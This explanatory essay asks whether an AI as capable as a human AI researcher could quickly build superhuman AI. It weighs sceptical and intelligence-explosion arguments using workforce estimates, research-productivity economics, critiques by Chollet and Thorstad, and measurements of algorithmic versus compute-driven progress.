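# Could an AI as good as a human AI researcher quickly build superhuman AI?

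## The question and the argument behind it

Several generations of able people have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since it became a field of research in the 1950s. The companies that lead the field now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, says in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

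Suppose a company closes that gap and builds a system that does the whole job as well as a skilled human researcher. How long would it then take to build AI far better than any human? Some people think it would take about as long as it would have without the system's help, perhaps a little less. Others think it could take only months.

### What the words mean

An *AI researcher-level system* is an AI that can do the whole job of a skilled human AI researcher, from choosing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. A program that writes flawless code but needs a person to decide what is worth trying does not qualify. The system needs no robot body or laboratory, because the job happens almost entirely on computers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use nearly the same threshold in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which is a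 system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

*Superhuman AI* means an AI that far exceeds the best people at practically all intellectual work. Chess programs have beaten every human for years, but they do not count because they excel only at chess. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in this general sense.

"Quickly" here means in months rather than years or decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), written by academics and AI company staff, defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Few people in the debate expect a very slow process. Even the gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries, according to the educational site AISafety.info.

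The *labour speedup* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get the same work done as they do with it. The *progress speedup* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before AI helped with research. At a progress speedup of 10, a decade's worth of progress takes one year. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up the research work but doesn't change the supply of chips or data. If so, the labour speedup must be larger than the progress speedup. Linch compares this to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time needed to build an atomic bomb.

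AI companies have begun to write such numbers into their own rules. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which Cotra (2026) sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, overall capabilities must improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation, not extra compute. This progress speedup of 2 would matter a great deal, but it is well short of fitting years of progress into months.

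### The sceptical argument

The case for expecting little runs as follows.

1. People with the ability of skilled AI researchers have worked on AI for decades.
2. Their progress was gradual, and in all that time they did not build a superhuman general system.
3. An AI researcher-level system has, by definition, the same ability as these people, so it gives the field more of an input that the field already has.
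4. More of that input speeds progress up only modestly.

If all four hold, AI would keep improving at roughly its earlier pace after the first system as good as a human AI researcher, and superhuman AI would be years or decades away.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Chess is a clear example for premise 2. Grace (2015) recounts in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that programs took about four decades to go from beginner's level to beating Garry Kasparov, then the strongest human player. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised a related doubt in 2016, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises. He asked why the human level should be a special threshold beyond which rapid self-improvement begins. People have always been at human level, and they have not set off rapid self-improvement.

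The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and there are two reasons to believe it. The new labour might be small compared with the existing research effort. Or it might be enormous but do little to speed up progress, because something other than a shortage of researchers is the constraint. Either reason would be enough for a sceptic, but the first is much weaker.

### The case for an explosion

The opposite view is about as old as the field. Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that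 because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, while an AI researcher-level system, by definition, only equals a skilled professional. A sceptic can therefore accept Good's whole argument and still think that getting from the researcher-level system to Good's machine will take decades.

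Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI could cover that stretch quickly because so many copies could work on the research at once. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that a leading AI lab has a few hundred research staff. Once AI can do their job, the lab could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers on the chips it owns, and soon afterwards run them at ten or more times human speed. Aschenbrenner forecast that this workforce would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The essay put the current rate of progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given result falls roughly threefold every year. Ten years of progress at that rate would reduce the compute needed by five orders of magnitude, a factor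 of 100,000.

The forecast requires less of each automated researcher than it may seem to, because it assumes that about a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, which Aschenbrenner calls conservative. The dates were bolder, with research automation more than 90% complete in 2027 or 2028, the tenfold pace in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

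This line of argument also attacks premise 3, because human and AI researchers of equal ability are still different inputs to research. A lab has to recruit and train people one by one, but it can train a single AI system and then copy it, and the copies can share what they learn. AI's total cognitive labour also grows more than 500 times faster than the human total, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which puts growth in global research effort at less than 5% a year.

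The AI's ability also doesn't stay equal to a human researcher's. If the first automated researchers improve AI software at all, the company can use the improved systems for research almost immediately, and this second generation is better or cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Premise 3 is therefore fairly accurate for the first generation of such systems but inaccurate for later ones.

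### What goes into AI progress

How far this argument holds depends on what drives AI progress. Eth and Davidson say progress comes from using more computing power and data, and from developing better software. For example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

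*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. They get more of it by spending more or by waiting for better chips. *Software* covers nearly everything else: the structure of the model, the training method, the techniques for getting good data, and the tools that surround a finished model. *Software progress*, or algorithmic progress, means gains from all of these with the hardware held fixed. These include gains in efficiency, when a new system matches an old one using less compute, and gains in capability, when it does something no earlier system could. The two overlap, because a developer who can train more efficiently can use the saved compute to train a larger and more capable model.

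*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress, which puts hardware and software on one scale. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, a developer with unchanged hardware has twice the effective compute. Data is harder to place on this scale. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028, so developers increasingly train models on synthetic data and on problems, such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

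Automated researchers would speed up progress in some of these inputs much more than in others. New chips and data centres take years to manufacture and build, however clever the designers, but software has no such delay. Most of the recent debate is therefore about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software so fast that years of progress happen in months or less, without more hardware.

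Software progress in turn depends on research labour and experiment compute. *Research labour* is the thinking work that goes into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. *Experiment compute* is the part of a developer's compute used to test research ideas. For example, a researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, and compares a small model trained with the change to one trained without it. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the test at a larger scale, because many improvements fade as models grow. Thinking and testing alternate throughout this process, and neither is much use without the other.

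A lab with enough chips for 100 experiments a week can't run 1,000 by hiring ten times as many researchers. But the extra researchers can help choose the 100 more carefully, catch bugs beforehand and learn more from each result. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* (σ) between labour and compute to describe how far this extra work can replace chips; a value near 0 means that labour can hardly replace compute at all. The *returns to research effort* (r) reflect how much harder new ideas become to find once the easy ones are taken. A fully automated research loop speeds up if r is above 1, keeps a constant pace if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

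The second reason for believing premise 4 is that labour could be plentiful while compute for experiments is scarce. Aschenbrenner credits the best version of this objection to a friend, James Bradbury. Academic machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the algorithmic progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that the academics number only in the thousands after adjusting for quality, that until recently most of them did not work on large language models, and that they cannot see what the labs have learned about training at scale. These replies are reasonable, but a lack of compute could still be part of the explanation. Academics lack both chips and inside knowledge, so the comparison does not show which shortage matters more.

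### How many researchers it would be

The size of the new workforce is easier to estimate than its effect. Chan and colleagues do it with one division. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, fragments averaging a little less than a word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. For a day of research they turn to a benchmark of AI research tasks by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, in which models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Then:

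10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the tokens per researcher-day are ten times higher or lower.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), which estimated each number in more than one way. Human thought runs at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day, and on that basis OpenAI's output matched that of 80 million people. Counting the tokens GPT-5 actually used on software tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, gives only about 100,000. Even this lowest figure is about ten times the number of people employed by all the leading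 AI labs together, which is roughly 10,000, including some who don't do research.

The calculation rests on several assumptions. The main one, which Chan and colleagues state themselves, is that a system with expert ability would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The first such system might well cost more. If it cost a hundred times as much, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000, which is still a very large laboratory. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for paying customers. Finally, the figure of 5 × 10⁵ tokens measures how much the models wrote in up to eight hours, which may not equal what a good researcher gets done in a day.

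The argument also assumes that progress grows in proportion to the number of researchers. But a million copies of one model may have the same ideas, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. The copies would also have to share the compute available for experiments. If 20 million of them used the chips on which a few thousand people run experiments today, each copy would have thousands of times less compute than each of those people has now.

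So the first reason for premise 4, that the addition would be small, is wrong by a wide margin unless running costs turn out to be extreme. The second reason still holds, and having more researchers strengthens it because each one gets less compute.

### Which premises the evidence can test

The record of human AI research bears on premises 1 and 2. It can show how many people worked on AI, what machines they used, and how gradual the gains were, but the field has never had a thousandfold jump in researchers, so the record cannot show what one would do. Measurements of how much past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms help to interpret premise 2. If the early decades were slow mainly because researchers lacked computing power, that slowness is weak evidence about the limits of human-level talent. The same finding would support the sceptic on premise 4, though, because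 adding automated researchers would not add chips.

Researchers can test premise 3 by giving people and AI systems the same research task, compute and time, and seeing whether the AI labour is equivalent to more human labour.

Premise 4 needs several kinds of evidence. Researchers use growth models to work out which values of r and σ would make it false, and statistical studies to estimate those values, mostly from years in which people did nearly all the research. Observations inside AI companies come closest to a direct test, since the companies are adding AI labour now and can see how the pace changes, but people still do part of the job. Expert forecasts record how informed people weigh all the other evidence, including some that the companies have not published, but they do not test any of the premises.

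## What decades of human research show

Seventy years of AI research have not produced a superhuman general system, but most of the effort is recent. John McCarthy and three colleagues planned the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name for just ten people. Today the leading AI labs together employ roughly 10,000 people, and academic machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers.

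These figures count different groups, so they give only a rough growth rate. If the field grew at a steady rate from ten researchers in 1956 to 30,000 now, it doubled about every six years, and half of all the working years people have spent on AI fall within the last six. Ten is probably too low, because others were already working on related problems. Starting from 100 gives a doubling time of eight or nine years, and the first half of the field's history, up to about 1991, still contains only around 6% of the work.

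On these assumptions, all AI research to date equals nine to twelve years of work by a field of today's size. The 20 million automated researchers in the central estimate by Chan and colleagues would put in the same number of working years in about a week. A workforce of 100,000, the lowest estimate, would need about three years. This comparison covers only time spent thinking. Human researchers also had seventy years of improving computers to run their experiments on, which no workforce could fit into a week. Still, premise 2 of the sceptical argument rests on calendar decades, which greatly overstate how much research people have done.

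### More researchers for the same progress

Other technologies have a longer and more carefully measured record. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. For most technologies they divided the yearly growth rate by the research effort behind it:

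research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity, which is research output per unit of effort. Effort is usually the effective number of researchers, calculated as total research spending divided by the average earnings of university graduates. For medicine, the paper counts publications or clinical trials as effort, and years of life saved or new drugs as output. If good ideas were as easy to find as ever, research productivity would stay constant, but it fell in almost every case the paper examined.

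| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout, while chip companies and their equipment suppliers kept raising their research effort. Research productivity across the industry fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on which spending counts as chip research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) give the same 18-fold figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. As in AI, much of the work is recent. If effort grew steadily, about half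 of the chip research in those 43 years took place in the last ten.

The decline has exceptions. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for cotton rose slightly when they counted work on crop protection as well as on seeds. A young field can also get easier before it gets harder. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and then its returns fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But the general pattern is not much disputed. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus about what the data show, despite an intense debate.

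This supports premise 4 less than it first seems to. The chip industry raised its research effort 18-fold without speeding up progress, but it did so over four decades. Chips became about three million times denser in that time, so the later researchers were working on much harder problems than the earlier ones. In the equation that Bloom and colleagues use, progress at any given moment is proportional to the number of researchers, so 18 times as many researchers in 1971 would have made progress 18 times as fast, at least at first.

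The assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers is generous for a sudden jump. Bloom and colleagues say that people would duplicate each other's work if the amount of research doubled in a single year, whereas a gradual rise leaves time to adjust. They also tried a weaker relationship, in which progress depends on the number of researchers raised to the power of 3/4. A thousandfold jump in researchers would then speed up progress about 180-fold instead of a thousandfold. No field in their data has had such a jump, so we can't tell from the record which figure is closer, or whether both are far too high.

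Bloom and colleagues used the historical record to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, which they express as a number, β. For chips, β is about 0.2, which means that each doubling in density raised the effort needed for the next doubling by about 15%. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so after productivity doubles, further growth takes more than ten times the effort. These values imply that a chip industry with ten times the researchers would improve faster than its original pace until chips had improved 100,000-fold. In the economy as a whole, the extra speed would be gone by the time productivity had doubled.

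Chips are the fastest-improving technology in the data, and also the one where ideas became harder to find at the slowest rate. Research productivity in chips fell steeply because the industry expanded its research so fast, not because the field was unusually close to running out of ideas.

### Science as a system that improves itself

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, draws a stronger conclusion from the history of science in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

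Chollet argues that science already improves itself, since it produces tools such as computers and the internet that speed up further research. If self-improvement led to explosive progress, science should have seen it long ago, but he thinks its progress has been roughly linear. Physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although vastly more people worked on it. When one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Scientists need longer training as knowledge accumulates, specialise more narrowly, and spend more of their time coordinating with each other. Chollet expects similar bottlenecks to slow a self-improving AI.

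The idea goes back to an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), which uses a small simulation. A new field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same total effort available, and each picks the discoveries that add up to the greatest impact. On average, the first researcher scores 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

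In a second model, an AI researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The AI's rate of progress falls towards zero unless it keeps getting exponentially more computing power. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If every discovery is worth 10% less than the last, all possible discoveries add up to a finite total, which limits how good an AI can get even if it learns them all. The model shows that progress eventually stops, but not whether it stops just above the human level or far above it. Chollet accepts that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries are available, and says that the model has no data behind it.

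Some data supports the claim that science advances linearly. In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet cites work by Michael Nielsen, who with Patrick Collison asked scientists to rate the significance of major discoveries from different periods. The ratings stayed roughly flat across physics, biology and medicine. But whether progress looks linear depends heavily on the scale. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for half a century, and an expert who rated each doubling as equally significant would call the same history linear. Flat significance scores don't settle whether a given stretch of progress could take less time, which is what matters for the question here.

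Chollet also offers an explanation for the steady pace that weakens the argument. He says science works like a market, in which society invests enough to get the progress it expects, and if investment drops, easier discoveries remain for others to make. If he is right, progress was steady partly because funders adjusted resources to keep it so. The history would then be weak evidence of what happens when a huge amount of new research labour arrives, whether or not anyone planned for it. Chollet calls the whole argument an intuition, not a proof.

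Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has advanced linearly, but blames human institutions, which a single AI system would not share. That reply is weak because he gives no evidence that institutions are the main cause, and the chip industry needed ever more researchers despite intense commercial competition. A better reply is that world economic output has grown exponentially for a long time, even though it too depends on many inputs that could have become bottlenecks, and people got around the bottlenecks one after another.

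Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players in three days, without using any human games from centuries of play. The history of human play was no guide to how long the program would need. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed, the program can play millions of games quickly, and each game has a clear winner. AI researchers have no comparable simulator for testing whether a training method works at a large scale.

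MIRI's reply also cites a single game of chess in 1999, in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on the internet with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly, because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. AI systems might share them better. But the game is also a reason not to estimate what many copies of an AI could do by multiplying their number by the ability of each one, since thousands of weaker players together still lost to one stronger player.

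### Thorstad's case against fast growth

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts the burden of proof on those who expect self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That requires growth to accelerate, or at least stay very fast, for a long time. Many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. A well-known 1960 model of world population fit past data but implied an infinite population by 2026.

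Thorstad uses the findings of Bloom and colleagues to argue that research is like fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. This difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. This argument is largely right, and most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept it. But part of the decline in research productivity comes from the researchers. Thorstad grants that people struggle to master a growing body of knowledge and that AI would find this easier. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing.

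Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Here too, whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, where every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Still, the transistor count of the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

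Much of the paper deals with two earlier arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The supporting example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person and helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

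Nick Bostrom argued that each further gain in machine intelligence would take less effort than the last, citing the rapid doubling of computing power under roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort put into chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but this does less damage to Bostrom's argument than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed for one more unit of capability, not for one more doubling. Over the same period, the number of transistors the industry added to a chip each year rose by a factor of millions, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. The stronger objection is that a machine with twice the transistors is not twice as intelligent.

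On the whole, Thorstad shows that the classic arguments for an intelligence explosion don't establish sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. But getting quickly from an AI as good as a human AI researcher to superhuman AI would require less growth than that. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Nobody knows how much research it would take to get from a system as good as a skilled researcher to one that far exceeds the best people at practically everything.

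### Where human researchers differ from automated ones

The history of human research is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when research produces its own researchers, because this hardly ever happened with people. A better chip let chip engineers use better design software, but a person still had to operate it, and the chip did not create more engineers or make the existing ones think faster. The number of engineers grew only as fast as companies could hire and train them.

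Bloom and colleagues report that chip density grew by about 35% a year, and that the industry needed about 7% more research effort each year to keep up that pace. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers at no cost, the workforce would have grown five times as fast as necessary, and progress would have accelerated. They also report that productivity in the US economy as a whole grew by about 1.5% a year, and that this took roughly 5% more research effort each year. The same feedback would have added researchers too slowly to sustain that pace, and productivity growth would have slowed.

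In the history of human research, there is one field where progress would have exploded if the field could have produced its own researchers, but the same is not true of the economy as a whole. Whether AI software is more like that field or the wider economy depends on its own returns to research effort, r, which neither Chollet nor Thorstad measured.

In one respect, this calculation makes an explosion look more likely than it should. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in money, which, as Chan and colleagues point out, paid for equipment as well as people's time. As the chip industry added researchers, it also added laboratories for them. Automated AI researchers would mostly have to share existing chips, so additional labour alone should achieve less than the historical figures imply.

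### If there were ten times fewer researchers

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Finished experiments would wait days for someone to look at the results, and many chips would sit idle because nobody had decided what to run on them. This thought experiment challenges the claim in Chollet's 2017 essay that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

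If so, Chollet's claim is wrong, and research labour does limit progress today. But multiplying that labour by ten might not speed progress up as much as cutting it to a tenth would slow it down. A bus company that lost nine-tenths of its drivers would have to cancel most of its services, but if it hired ten times as many drivers and bought no buses, it could add only a few services at night.

Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster, because they would choose smaller and quicker experiments. He guessed that giving the same people computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. Aschenbrenner's guess was far lower, with a million times more research effort making progress only ten times faster.

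These guesses are easier to judge when applied to less research labour than we have today. Yudkowsky's figures imply that researchers who worked ten times slower would make progress at about a quarter of today's pace. Aschenbrenner's imply that a tenfold cut in research effort would still leave progress at about two-thirds of today's pace. That drop seems too small, which suggests that labour matters more than this at the current size of the field. But both could be roughly right over different ranges, since labour may have a strong effect near today's numbers and a weaker one once researchers outnumber the experiments they can run.

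The thought experiment is still needed because the past pace of AI and chip research doesn't show how fast either field would move now at a tenth of today's size. Both were once that small, but their researchers were working on easier problems with much less computing power.

### A problem that stayed open for decades

A recent result in mathematics tests the sceptic's inference more directly. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the terms and the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly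 even for a large grid. The AI systems proved that, over ordinary numbers, no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Lance Fortnow, who works in the same field, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

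Very able people had failed to solve this problem for more than four decades, but AI did not need decades to solve it. That is enough to refute the general rule that a problem people have failed to solve for decades will take AI about as long. Companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom the ones they fail on, so this is a selected case. It is also weak evidence about ability outside mathematics.

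AI researchers have to run experiments that use compute to find out whether a promising idea for a new training method works. Mathematicians, by contrast, don't need expensive experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. Both companies' proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that does this.

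## How much past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

AI companies train their models with more compute every year and also improve their algorithms. To separate the two effects, researchers compare models from different years and estimate how much less compute the newer ones need to reach the same score.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made this comparison for image recognition. They rebuilt programs that came after AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's performance. Direct comparisons are rarer for language models, because a developer with a better method usually trains a more capable model instead of reproducing an old one with less compute. So researchers estimate the reduction in compute by fitting a statistical model to the results of many systems.

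### The early estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. Their starting point was a known regularity, that loss falls in a predictable way as developers enlarge the model and its training data:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

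Here N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The paper treats a year of software progress as if it multiplied N and D by fixed amounts. Fitting the equation shows which amounts best explain why newer models beat older ones of the same size.

The estimated compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold in that time, so it contributed more than algorithms did. A second method, which averages how much each factor improves the predictions when added in different orders, attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute and the rest to algorithms. Larger models and more data explained about 93% of the improvement from an early transformer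 in 2018 to GPT-3.

Ho and colleagues gave good reasons not to take the 22,000 figure literally. Their data contains no gain that large, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with anywhere near today's compute. Compute and algorithms also improved together, so it is hard for any statistical method to separate their effects.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Predicting the next word is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and most tests of practical ability don't last long. Old models score near zero on a hard test, and a few years later new models all score near 100%. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D:

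score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the 1,324 known scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks, for example because one model was run on both.

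The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version that estimates uncertainty better, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, for its own models.

A single number for overall capability predicts most test scores fairly well. It is also consistent with a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. But it can't capture everything, and Claude models, for example, do better on coding than it predicts and worse on a test that uses images.

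In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) after that, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The pace more than doubled after one new training method, which people developed with little help from AI, so a similar jump in future would not by itself show that automated researchers had caused it.

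### Training efficiency on the new scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses the capability scores to separate compute from software:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-5 is about one unit above the original GPT-4.

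They then calculated b for the best models of each period and found that it rose by about 0.30 a year. Matching one year's gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. On this estimate, training efficiency improves 6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four and a half months, almost twice as often as in the 2024 estimate. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so software contributed a little over half.

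This estimate is very uncertain. The value of k rests on twelve models from one company, and the three generations give different results. Llama 2 implies that efficiency improves 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

This calculation also counts any progress that training compute doesn't explain as software progress. That includes gains from better data and from reasoning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate that the gains from reasoning are equivalent to using ten times more compute in a model's initial training. But reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, so some of the apparent software progress depends on extra compute when the model runs.

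### Gains that grow with scale

Both estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption by training models themselves (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

The researchers began with *ablation* experiments, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. They took a small modern transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and replaced its parts with older versions. Most of the improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

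Some improvements were too hard to test this way, such as better data and designs that use only part of the network for each word. With generous estimates for these from other research, the total came to about 76, nearly 300 times less than the 22,000 that the statistical method had found.

A second set of experiments explained most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target loss, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a harder target, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times less. If this trend holds at larger scales, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels, even for an early version of the transformer.

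The other gain that depended on scale came from a change in how developers spend their compute. Until 2022, many followed advice from OpenAI researchers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. The old advice wasted more compute as training runs grew, and by 2023 correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain. The remaining improvements gave a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, the three gains come to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two that grow with scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

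This means that growth in compute can be measured as software progress. If nobody had invented anything after 2017 and companies had only bought more chips, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would still have grown every year, and the usual methods would have recorded this as algorithmic progress. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, companies train the same modern design on ever more compute. Its efficiency rises 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays constant compared with an ordinary transformer.

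So part of the measured software progress needs growing compute. That part would stop in a software intelligence explosion, because the hardware stays fixed. Estimates of r based on the measured rates may therefore be too high.

New algorithms could still bring large gains on fixed hardware. Switching to transformers brought large gains with the compute available in 2017, and companies now have far more, so a comparable discovery might immediately bring even larger ones. Recognising such an algorithm may be harder than inventing it, because it can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing one, and larger experiments need more compute.

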